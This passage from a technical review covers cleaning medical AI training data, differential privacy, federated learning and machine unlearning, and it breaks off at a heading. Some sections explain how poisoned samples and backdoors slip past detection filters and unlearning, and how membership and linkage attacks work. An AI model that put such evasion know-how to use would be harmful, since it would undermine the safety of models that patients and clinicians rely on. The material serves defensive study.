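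Duplicates that appear in both the training and test data inflate a model's score. When Gröger and colleagues removed the problems that SelfClean found from the Fitzpatrick 17k test data, a simple classifier's score fell by 4.1 points. Cleaning the training data as well changed the score by only 0.1 points.

### Confident learning

Confident learning flags labels that contradict a classifier's predictions. The developer trains the classifier on part of the data, has it predict the labels of the rest, and repeats this until every sample has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it.

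In an invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 200 are labelled "pneumonia" and 800 are labelled "normal". The classifier gives the first group an average pneumonia probability of 0.80 and the second an average normal probability of 0.90. The method uses these averages as the thresholds for a confident prediction. An X-ray labelled "normal" with a pneumonia probability of 0.85 is therefore a suspected error. If its pneumonia probability were 0.60, it would reach neither threshold and the method would leave it out.

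| Given label | Confidently pneumonia | Confidently normal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (200) | 150 | 20 | 30 |
| Normal (800) | 30 | 700 | 70 |

The table contains 20 + 30 = 50 suspected errors. To estimate the number in the whole set, the method scales each row up to include the X-rays it left out:

200 × 20/170 + 800 × 30/730 ≈ 23.5 + 32.9 ≈ 56 errors, or 5.6 per cent.

Confident learning works well for random mistakes that are easy to see. When Gröger and colleagues randomly changed labels in a set of X-rays sorted by body part, it detected the changes with an AUC of 0.97. On the real errors in CleanPatrick, it did no better than guessing. Nearly a third of the labels in that dataset were wrong, and skin diseases are much harder to tell apart than a chest and a knee.

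The method also misses mistakes that follow a pattern, because the classifier learns the pattern. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models tend to reproduce a dataset's labelling mistakes. A classifier trained on labels that miss 99 per cent of enlarged hearts would predict "not enlarged" for almost all of them, so the table would show the wrong labels as agreeing with the predictions.

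### Image-text similarity scores

A developer can use BiomedCLIP or a similar model to compare the embeddings of each image and its text, then review or discard the pairs that match worst. This should catch obvious mismatches, such as a knee scan paired with a chest report. It may miss a report that has lost the word "no", because losing that word may hardly change the embedding.

Fytas and colleagues tested whether several chest X-ray models could recognise disease from the similarity between an image and a short description. For collapsed and fluid-filled lung tissue, some models had AUCs below 0.5, so the description tended to match healthy patients better than sick ones. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) points to a possible reason. It used BiomedCLIP to find the three X-rays most similar to each of 28 disease-free X-rays, and for 24 of the 28, at least one of the three had an abnormal report.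 The similarity depended more on anatomy and on how the X-ray was taken than on disease. A filter that uses such scores might therefore approve a scan paired with another patient's report if the two patients' scans showed the same part of the body from the same angle.

### Outliers, rare diseases and ordinary-looking poison

Outlier detectors flag samples whose embeddings lie far from the others. SelfClean finds off-topic images by repeatedly merging the closest groups of images and noting which join last. For wrong labels, it compares an image's distance to the nearest image with the same label (d_same) and to the nearest with a different label (d_other):

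score = d_other² / (d_same² + d_other²).

A low score means the label may be wrong. If a photograph labelled "psoriasis" is at a distance of 0.3 from the nearest other psoriasis photograph and 0.1 from the nearest eczema photograph, its score is 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1.

A correct label for a rare disease can get the same score as a wrong label. If the set contains only two photographs of the disease, taken on different parts of the body, they may lie far from each other and close to photographs of a common rash. Gröger and colleagues warn that SelfClean may flag rare diseases, and they advise against deleting samples just because they are flagged. SelfClean can also run without human review, but in that mode it estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of the Fitzpatrick 17k labels were wrong, while the crowd workers later put the figure at 32 per cent.

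Poisoned samples, by contrast, can look normal. If an attacker pairs an ordinary X-ray with another patient's ordinary report, neither is an outlier, and varying the wording defeats a search for duplicates. Confident learning may also fail to flag poisoned samples that share a trigger. It checks each part of the data with a classifier trained on the rest, which will contain other samples with the trigger, so the classifier can learn the attacker's label and predict it. Deleting samples that look odd could therefore remove rare diseases and leave the poison in the data. Trigger scans and knowledge-graph checks look for different signs, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

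### Estimating a sample's influence

Another approach is to estimate what each sample does to the model. Retraining without the sample would answer this directly, but nobody can do that for millions of samples. A cheaper estimate uses gradients. A training step on sample s changes the weights by −ηgₛ, where gₛ is the sample's gradient and η is the step size. The loss on a trusted case v then changes by about

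−η (gₛ · gᵥ).

If the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 0.5), their dot product is −1.5, so training on the sample is harmful because it raises the loss on the trusted case. Each sample's total is the sum of these changes over many training steps and trusted cases. Data valuation is a related method that averages the effect of adding a sample to many subsets of the data, which takes far more computation.

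For a model like LLaVA-Med, each full gradient contains about seven billion numbers, so developers have to compress the gradients or compute them for only some of the weights. The result also depends on the trusted cases. If none involves warfarin, a false claim about warfarin will seem harmless. An accurate sample about a rare disease will seem useless if no trusted case involves that disease, and a developer who removes the samples that seem least useful would remove it.

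### Review by language models

Language models are good at checking labels against reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to assign 18 labels to each of 24,434 chest CT reports from the public collection CT-RATE. The model agreed with 96.4 per cent of the existing labels, leaving nearly 16,000 disagreements. Almost a third of these concerned enlarged lymph nodes, apparently because some reports had been labelled as showing disease merely for mentioning a small node.

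When radiologists reviewed a sample of the disputed labels, they agreed with GPT-5.4 on 91 of 99 about lymph nodes and 72 of 97 about other conditions. Accepting every correction would fix many more labels than it broke, but roughly a quarter of the changes outside lymph nodes would be wrong. On 100 randomly chosen reports, the existing labels had an F1 score of 93.8 per cent, GPT-5.4's had 95.1, and a majority vote of three models had 96.0. The models were given only the text, so they could not have found the enlarged hearts that the reports left out.

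Open-ended review is much less reliable. Thelwall asked the three models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. In a healthcare journal, they flagged 86, 94 and 99 per cent of the articles that received a usable answer. A manual check of 30 articles from all the journals in the study found only two plausible problems, along with some trivial ones such as a missing decimal point, although that error could be fatal in a drug dose. All three models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may be more selective.

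### Expert re-reading

Experts can check a sample of the data. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 chest radiologists saw X-rays beside labels that a language model had extracted, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". This is quick, but seeing the suggested labels may influence the radiologists. Fytas and colleagues avoided this influence by having two radiologists label each image independently and a senior colleague settle disagreements, which takes at least twice the work.

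Checking labels against the reports alone cannot reveal what the reports omitted. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a check of this kind, in which one radiologist tested the labelling software on 687 reports. It was a reasonable test of how well the software extracted labels from the text.

Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In CleanPatrick, three dermatologists agreed almost perfectly on near-duplicates but only moderately on wrong diagnoses. Their majority verdict matched the crowd's on 67 per cent of the diagnoses they checked, so the estimate that 32 per cent of labels are wrong is uncertain.

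### What a good filter flags when errors are rare

Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of bad samples (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones (a specificity of 95 per cent). Every tool tested on the wrong diagnoses in CleanPatrick did far worse. If 1 sample in 1,000 is bad, then in a set of 100,000 the filter catches 95 of the 100 bad samples and wrongly flags 4,995 good ones, or about 53 for each bad one it catches.

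With p as the share of bad samples, the number of false alarms per bad sample caught is

0.05 × (1 − p) / (0.95 × p).

If 32 per cent of samples are bad, as in CleanPatrick, there is about one false alarm for every nine bad samples caught. If 1 in 10,000 is bad, which may be more realistic for poison, there are 526 false alarms for each bad sample caught. The same filter can therefore be very useful for finding common labelling mistakes but nearly useless for finding a rare attack.

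Running the flagged samples through a second filter of the same quality would still flag about 90 bad samples and 250 good ones, or fewer than three false alarms for each bad sample. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Two filters that both react to unusual images would tend to wrongly flag the same rare diseases.

Deleting everything the first filter flags would remove only 5 per cent of the good data, which a developer with millions of samples might accept. But the loss may be uneven. If 100 of the 100,000 samples show a rare disease, the filter could flag all 100 and its specificity would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Before deleting anything, a developer should count the flagged samples for each rare disease and have a specialist read them.

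## Limiting what a model can learn from one patient

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. The limit is mathematical, so it holds even against attacks not yet invented. Data cleaning, by contrast, removes only the private details and errors that someone finds. But strong differential privacy makes models less accurate, especially on rare cases. Many published guarantees also cover only a single image or passage of text, while one patient may have contributed dozens.

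### The guarantee

Suppose a developer could train a model on a dataset D that includes Ana Ruiz's X-ray, or on D′, the same dataset without it. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, usually about one divided by the number of records. When δ is zero (pure epsilon-privacy), adding the X-ray can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. That is 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 and 2,981 at an epsilon of 8.

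The outcomes include anything that people later do with the model. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a heart patient deciding whether to join a clinical trial. An insurer that learned of the condition would add $600 to the patient's premium to cover an extra 2 per cent chance of a stroke costing $30,000. If the researchers analyse the trial with an epsilon of 1, the insurer's estimate of the risk can rise from 0.01 per cent to at most 0.027 per cent, adding about $5 to the premium. The guarantee covers only what the patient's own participation reveals. If the trial shows that the condition causes strokes, an insurer that already knows the patient has it can still charge more.

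### Training with noise

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 medical studies, most of which used a method called DP-SGD. It changes each training step as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each one. Ordinary training needs only the average.
2. It clips any gradient longer than a chosen limit C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|). If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
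3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum. It then divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
4. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon spent so far, and training stops when it reaches the budget.

Rare details such as the name "Lucía" tend to produce large gradients, so clipping affects them most. If σ is 1, the noise in any direction is typically as large as the maximum contribution from one record, which makes Ana's report hard to detect in the update. If 1,000 reports in the batch all contain the phrase "no pleural effusion", their contributions toward learning it add up and stand out from the noise.

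The simplest way to calculate total privacy loss is to add up the epsilons of all the training steps. Ten thousand steps at 0.01 each would total 100. Modern accounting methods give a tighter total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the same training would total about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

Querying the finished model uses up no more of the privacy budget, because its answers depend only on weights that are already fixed. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this correctly in their theory section but later write that repeated queries use up the budget. That is true only of systems that go back to the patient data to answer queries or keep training on it.

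### A ceiling on membership inference

The definition also limits how well anyone can tell whether Ana's X-ray was in the training data. Let t be a test's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. These are the probabilities of the same set of outcomes with and without her X-ray, so under pure epsilon-privacy

t ≤ e^ε × f.

Applying the swapped version to the outcomes that the test does not flag gives

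1 − f ≤ e^ε × (1 − t).

The AUC is the area under the curve of t plotted against f. Each inequality keeps that curve below a straight line, and the two lines cross where t = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and f = 1 − t. The best curve an attacker could achieve runs straight from (0, 0) to this crossing point and then straight to (1, 1). The area under it is

½ft + ½(1 − f)(1 + t) = ½t(1 − t) + ½t(1 + t) = t,

so the highest possible AUC is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

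| Epsilon | Highest possible AUC | Most members a test can catch at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 8, a common choice in medical studies, the guarantee therefore rules out almost nothing. Actual attacks usually succeed much less than the guarantee's upper limit allows, because that limit covers the most exposed record possible and an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. A hospital that trains at an epsilon of 8 probably gets real protection, but it has to measure that protection by testing the model with attacks, because the guarantee is too weak to establish it.

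### One patient, many records

If the guarantee covers one record and Ana has five in the dataset, removing her means removing five records, and each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of e^ε. At an epsilon of 1 per record, her epsilon is 5, and the ceiling on the AUC rises from 0.73 to 0.993. MIMIC-CXR has almost six X-rays per patient on average.

Multiplying in this way can overstate the privacy loss. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that converting a finished record-level guarantee into a group guarantee generally gives a loose bound, and it calculates a tighter one directly from the noise. Each extra record still weakens the protection.

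To protect patients rather than individual records, as Knolle and colleagues recommend, a developer can combine all of a patient's gradients before clipping, so that five X-rays count for no more than one, or keep only a few records per patient. Both methods require knowing which records belong to the same person, but de-identification can destroy that information. Ana's X-ray entered the training set once from the hospital and once from a published case report, so software would probably count her as two patients.

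Patient-level protection could also make diagnoses more reliable for people who return to the same hospital. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained models on patients' earlier records and tested them on later ones. Training on a patient's earlier records shifted some predictions towards that patient's earlier state of health, in a few cases by more than 70 percentage points. Models were less likely to detect a new condition if they had trained on records from when the patient was healthier. A guarantee that covers all of a patient's records would limit this effect too, because the outcomes it covers include predictions about later scans.

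### The cost in accuracy

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues trained classifiers on 193,311 German chest X-rays and on 1,625 abdominal CT scans, about half of which showed pancreatic cancer. The privacy guarantee covered one image for the X-rays and one patient for the CT scans. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) compares models with different pretraining. The table also includes two results from the review. The first four rows give AUC for diagnosis and the last two give accuracy, all in per cent.

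| Source | Task | No privacy | Epsilon about 8 to 10 | Epsilon about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 89.7 | 87.4 | 85.0 |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Pancreatic cancer on CT | 99.7 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| *Differential privacy representation geometry* | Pretrained on MIMIC | 90.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| *Differential privacy representation geometry* | Pretrained on everyday photographs | 88.8 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
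| Mohammadi and colleagues | Brain MRI | 90.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Skin lesions | 69 | 61 | 43 (epsilon 3) |

Pretraining on similar medical images helps private training a great deal, because the model then has less to learn from the noisy updates. But the privacy guarantee covers only the records used in private training. The chest X-ray classifier in the first row was also pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, without privacy protection for the Boston patients in that dataset. This pretraining is part of the reason that protecting the German patients reduced performance only modestly.

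The smallest groups did not always have the largest drops in AUC. People under 30 supplied under 3 per cent of the German training X-rays, but at the strictest privacy setting, an epsilon of 0.29, their AUC fell by 5.2 points, compared with 6.9 points for people aged 80 and over. The difficulty of the diagnosis mattered more than the number of examples. At an epsilon of 7.89, the AUC fell by 3.8 points for congestion, which was hard to diagnose even without privacy protection, and by 1.6 points for fluid around the right lung.

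People with rare diseases can take little reassurance from these results, because the study did not include any rare diseases. Even its least common finding appeared in 2,602 test images. The review found only five studies of how privacy affects different groups of patients, and those studies looked at age, sex and race.

### Language models and rare facts

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a text-only language model with one billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy. Google used about 518,000 passages in each update to keep the noise small relative to the signal, compared with 128 images in the chest X-ray study. Google then prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

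The formal privacy guarantee is an epsilon of 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. A long patient history could fill several passages, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For seven copies of a one-passage document, simple multiplication gives an epsilon of 14. The test for memorisation is therefore more reassuring than the guarantee, although it would miss a short fact such as a name.

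VaultGemma answered 11 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40 per cent for a similar-sized Gemma 3 model and 6 per cent for GPT-2, released in 2019. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had these models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each statement against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's statements and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1 per cent, although it was released before the Wikipedia articles existed.

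The researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to test how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. Without private training, one appearance in each of 15 passes through the data was enough. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency, and a larger dataset might lower them. Private training also suppresses rare drug interactions along with patients' surnames, because it has no way to distinguish them. The models in the study filled these gaps with false statements.

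A developer could reduce the problem by using ordinary training to teach the model medical facts from public literature, and private training only for patient records. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did little damage to what a model already knew. This approach would not protect patients in published case reports, like Ana.

Evidence on multimodal models is thin, but one study shows a risk that private training does not address. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who uses an image-text model to match de-identified X-rays with a separate collection of reports. After the attacker narrowed the reports by sex, age band and type of view, about 68 of the best model's 100 most confident matches were correct. With a larger collection of reports, about 37 were correct.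 Fine-tuning the final layers of another model did not make such matching less successful than with the public version. The attack relies on a general ability to match images with reports, which extends to patients the model never trained on, so limiting the influence of each training record cannot prevent it.

### Small losses and rare diseases

Knolle and colleagues are optimistic that privately trained medical models can improve care worldwide, citing research in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly. In the same paper, they call a trade-off between privacy and performance inevitable because they think models must memorise rare cases.

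Both statements can be true, because rare diseases have little effect on average accuracy. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and private training reduces its detection rate from 80 per cent to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points.

The definition of differential privacy itself limits how much a model can learn about the very rarest diseases. Suppose only one patient in the training data has a certain disease, and a model trained without that patient would recognise it in a new case 1 per cent of the time. With pure patient-level privacy at an epsilon of 1, adding the patient can raise that to 2.7 per cent at most. With three such patients, the maximum is 20 per cent. From about five patients upwards, the definition allows almost any improvement, although the noise may still prevent it. The optimism is therefore well founded for common findings in large image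 collections, but a model with strong patient-level privacy can't learn a disease from only one or two recorded cases.

### Poisoned samples

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker's samples. If a clean model gives a particular harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, one poisoned sample at an epsilon of 1 can raise that to at most 2.7 per cent, and four can raise it to at most 55 per cent. For the 250 documents that sufficed to plant a backdoor in pretraining experiments, the factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits. The resulting limit is far above a probability of 1, so the bound guarantees no protection. To hold 250 samples to a factor of 2.7, a developer would need an epsilon of 0.004 per sample, far stricter than any setting in the medical studies above.

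The attack could still fail even if the privacy bound doesn't rule it out. Clipping limits how much each poisoned sample can change the weights, and a model that can't learn a true fact from 900 repetitions might not learn a false one either. But poisoned samples all push the weights in the same direction, as common medical knowledge does, so enough of them will stand out from the noise. Patient-level privacy would help against an attacker who adds many records under one patient's number, but not against one who invents 250 patients.

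### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital computes an update on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the updates and returns the new model. Because the raw records stay at each hospital, a breach at the server does less damage, and hospitals may find it easier to take part.

In federated learning, if each hospital sends one gradient and the server weights it by the number of records, the average is exactly the gradient that pooled training would have produced. The finished model can therefore memorise "Lucía" just as well as one trained on pooled data, and anyone who can query it can run the same attacks. Knolle and colleagues state that federated learning gives no protection against their membership attacks.

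The model updates shared in federated learning can also leak training data. Aroua and colleagues describe research that recovered substantial parts of the training text from a single language model update. Adding differential privacy can prevent this. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* reports attempts to rebuild a training X-ray from the model that one participant had shared. With an epsilon of 10, the rebuilt images showed nothing recognisable, and software that guessed the patient's sex from them did no better than chance. An epsilon of 10 puts almost no limit on membership inference, but rebuilding a whole image takes far more information than determining whether it was in the training data.

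Hospitals can add the noise themselves or let the server add it. Adding it locally protects patients even if the server can't be trusted, but usually reduces accuracy more.

### Synthetic records

A hospital could also train a generator on its records and share only the synthetic patients it produces. Without differential privacy, this does not guarantee privacy, and image generators have copied many of their training scans. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two generators on the health records of 5,831 people in rural Korea. On average, membership inference did about no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5), but some people were more exposed than others, as with diagnostic models.

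The researchers avoided differential privacy because its noise can distort the patterns of rare conditions, but those patterns were hard to preserve even without the noise. Only 48 people in the data had a history of stroke. Classifiers trained on the real records detected none of the strokes in the test data. Those trained on one generator's output detected some but were less accurate overall. Each test set contained only about five strokes, so the difference is weak evidence that synthetic data helps.

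If the generator is differentially private, its output and every model trained on that output keep the same guarantee, so a hospital can share the synthetic data without using more of its privacy budget. Accuracy still suffers. In one study in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, the AUC for synthetic health records fell from 0.80 without privacy to 0.68 at an epsilon of 10 and 0.66 at an epsilon of 1. For a multimodal model, the generator would also have to produce images and reports that agree with each other. If it paired a healthy-looking lung with a pneumonia report, it would still protect the patients in its own training data, but it would add false samples to the training data of any model that used its output.

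## Removing private data and false facts from a trained model

Machine unlearning, which is meant to undo the effect of bad samples without full retraining, has had limited success so far. In the main test on a medical multimodal model, one method removed most of the invented patient details, but no method removed false medical statements without damaging correct knowledge. Other studies have found that removed content can return when someone trains the model further or compresses it.

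### Why developers want an alternative to retraining

The surest way to remove a sample's effect is to retrain the model without it. This is expensive, and usually impossible for a hospital that adapted a company's base model, because the hospital doesn't have the original training data.

The case for unlearning is weaker when the bad samples entered during fine-tuning. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that a developer can then go back to the model from before the fine-tuning without losing any of its earlier skill. The developer would still have to repeat the fine-tuning on cleaned data, but for a small dataset that may take only a few hours.

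### Five ways to change the loss

Unlearning starts with a forget set, F, of samples whose effect the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, R, of samples whose effect the model should keep. Xu and colleagues tested five methods, each of which trains the model a little further with a different loss.

In the table, A(S) is the average training loss over a set S, and F′ is the forget set with every answer replaced by "I don't know". D(R) measures how much the model's predictions on the retain set differ from its predictions before unlearning.

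| Method | Loss to minimise | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −A(F) | Make the forget set's answers less likely |
| Gradient difference | A(R) − A(F) | The same, while training on the retain set |
| KL minimisation | D(R) − A(F) | The same, while keeping predictions on the retain set unchanged |
| "I don't know" tuning | A(F′ ∪ R) | Replace the unwanted answers with a refusal |
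| LLMU | D(R) − A(F) + A(F′ ∪ R) | Combine KL minimisation and "I don't know" tuning |

D(R) is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. For one token, the divergence is

Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new),

summed over all possible tokens. If the old model gave "effusion" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

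Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss it maximizes, −ln p, keeps growing as the probability p of the answer to be forgotten approaches zero. "I don't know" tuning has a natural stopping point because its loss stops falling once the model reliably gives the refusal. With 351 samples to forget and 3,960 to retain, gradient difference gives each forget sample about 11 times the weight of a retain sample, while "I don't know" tuning weights all samples equally.

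### The MLLMU-Med benchmark

Xu and colleagues introduced the MLLMU-Med benchmark in August 2025. For the privacy task, they took English questions and answers about CT, X-ray and MRI images from the SLAKE dataset. They generated fake names, contact details and appointment dates with software, then used GPT-4o to work them into the question, the answer or both. For the false-facts task, they used MM-Skin, a dataset of skin images from textbooks. They had GPT-4o write answers with a wrong diagnosis or outdated advice, and people checked that the answers were plausible but wrong.

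The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA-Med on the altered samples and had GPT-4o rate how closely the model's answers matched them. They kept the samples with the highest ratings, so the benchmark favours content the model had learned well.

| Task | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private details (SLAKE) | 351 | 3,960 | 1,500 |
| False facts (MM-Skin) | 300 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

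For each task, they used LoRA to fine-tune LLaVA-Med on the forget and retain sets together, then applied the five methods. They scored open-ended answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and BLEU, which also counts matching sequences of words. Good unlearning should lower these scores on the forget set and leave them unchanged on the other two sets.

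### Results for private details

The table gives ROUGE-1 and BLEU as percentages, separated by a slash. The accuracy column covers yes/no questions about the images in the forget set.

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Yes/no accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-Med | 19.4 / 5.2 | 8.0 / 0.4 | 8.0 / 0.3 | 54.2 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 71.1 / 31.7 | 77.2 / 18.8 | 73.1 / 18.1 | 87.8 | – |
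| Gradient ascent | 63.6 / 33.6 | 77.5 / 18.7 | 73.9 / 18.1 | 87.0 | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference | 44.3 / 10.2 | 76.9 / 18.4 | 72.8 / 17.7 | 75.6 | 1.05 |
| KL minimisation | 49.7 / 9.2 | 77.0 / 17.2 | 72.7 / 16.3 | 64.1 | 0.99 |
| "I don't know" tuning | 25.5 / 12.1 | 77.6 / 18.7 | 74.1 / 18.2 | 72.1 | 1.26 |
| LLMU | 64.0 / 23.0 | 77.8 / 18.7 | 73.7 / 18.1 | 88.4 | 0.87 |

"I don't know" tuning was clearly the best method, reducing the ROUGE score on the forget set from 71.1 to 25.5 while barely changing the other scores. KL minimisation lowered accuracy on yes/no questions from 87.8 to 64.1 per cent. The answers to these questions contained no private details, so the model had lost correct medical knowledge about those images.

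The last column is the Unlearning Efficiency Score, which combines the three ROUGE scores:

score = retain + test − forget − penalties.

The penalties are any fall on the retain or test set and any rise on the forget set, compared with the fine-tuned model. None applies to "I don't know" tuning, so its score is

0.776 + 0.741 − 0.255 = 1.26.

By the same formula, the fine-tuned model would score 0.79 with no unlearning, so a score of zero does not mean that nothing changed, and gradient ascent and LLMU achieved very little. Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the forget set from 5 to 30 per cent of the retain set. They describe the scores, mostly above 0.8, as consistently high, but many may be only slightly better than the score without unlearning.

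### Results for false facts

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Printed score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-Med | 32.1 / 7.9 | 35.4 / 10.1 | 35.8 / 10.2 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | 48.6 / 27.9 | 58.5 / 38.7 | 42.1 / 15.9 | – | 0.52 |
| Gradient ascent | 48.1 / 27.1 | 58.4 / 38.5 | 41.9 / 15.9 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 16.1 / 1.3 | 27.6 / 11.6 | 15.2 / 1.6 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
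| KL minimisation | 39.7 / 17.4 | 47.1 / 24.5 | 36.8 / 12.0 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| "I don't know" tuning | 48.9 / 28.0 | 62.4 / 44.9 | 41.6 / 15.6 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LLMU | 46.2 / 25.8 | 57.2 / 38.2 | 41.3 / 16.3 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The printed scores differ slightly from those the formula gives, but the ranking is the same. Gradient difference removed the false answers but badly damaged the model, whose ROUGE scores on correct material fell below those of the original LLaVA-Med. KL minimisation lowered scores more on the retain set than on the forget set. The other three methods removed almost nothing. "I don't know" tuning scored slightly above the untouched model only because its answers on the retain set improved.

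### Why private details came out more easily

Training can make a model less likely to produce an invented surname without affecting its diagnoses, because the surname has little connection to the rest of what the model has learned. A false diagnosis is harder to remove because it uses the same words and image features as correct ones. If a sample wrongly calls a rash eczema, making "eczema" less likely for that image can also make it less likely for patients who have eczema. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the skin data, which covers many kinds of image and body part.

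However, the measurements exaggerate the difference. Fine-tuning had raised the ROUGE score on the forget set by 52 points in the privacy task but only 16 in the false-facts task, so there was much less to remove in the false-facts task. ROUGE is also poor at detecting a corrected diagnosis. "This is psoriasis" shares two of its three words with "This is eczema", so a model that replaced the false answer with the true one would still score 67 per cent.

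The training settings differed too. The researchers fine-tuned on the private details for three epochs and on the false facts for two, at a learning rate ten times lower. If they used the same rates for unlearning, the lower rate could explain why "I don't know" tuning had so little effect on the false facts, but it can't be the whole explanation, because gradient difference changed the model drastically in the same task.

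### When some bad samples stay hidden

MLLMU-Med gives each unlearning method a complete list of the samples to remove. In practice, a developer has to find those samples first, and the available detection tools miss many. Unlearning can still work when a known patient asks for deletion, provided the developer can find all of that patient's records. It is much less suited to poisoning, because the developer has no list of the poisoned samples.

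*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1 per cent of the training data had been manipulated. Even when the researchers knew 80 per cent of the manipulated samples, deleting those and retraining did not remove the harm, because the new model learned it again from the remaining 20 per cent. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents, the same clean-up would leave 250, which was enough to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments described earlier.

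The unlearning method Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a particular backdoor when the researchers knew only 10 per cent of the manipulated samples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on this method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that existing unlearning methods failed against several types of poisoning and offered limited benefit over retraining.

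### What a low score means

Word overlap is a reasonable measure for some kinds of content. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 measures on multimodal models that had or had not learned a set of personal profiles. BLEU separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91, and ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1, did so with an AUC of 0.87. These two measures were also the most reliable overall once the researchers accounted for compression and further training. A model is unlikely to reproduce the wording of a personal profile it has not learned, so overlap is good evidence that it has learned one. Overlap is weaker evidence for medical statements, because true and false answers share so many words.

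A model can also stop producing an answer but still recognise it. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested removing false transfer rumours about footballers. A method that teaches the model to decline lowered the score for repeating the rumours from 9.86 to 1.59 out of 10. But when a multiple-choice question included the rumour as an option, the model still chose it 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent before.

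Very low scores on the removed data can be a bad sign. Xu and colleagues split the private samples into three batches and removed them one after another. After the third round, the ROUGE score on that batch was 1.4 with "I don't know" tuning and 0.0 with LLMU. They call this complete forgetting, but the original LLaVA-Med, which had never seen the private details, scored 25.2 on the same batch. Scores near zero suggest that the model now refuses to answer any question about those images. A refusal hides the patient's name but leaves a doctor without an answer about the scan. If the model refuses only for certain images, it may also reveal whose records the developer removed.

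Of the methods Chen and colleagues compared, gradient ascent best resisted attempts to recover removed content. But it also lowered the model's score for useful skill from 0.421 to 0.066, so the model probably resisted because it had lost the ability to answer at all.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

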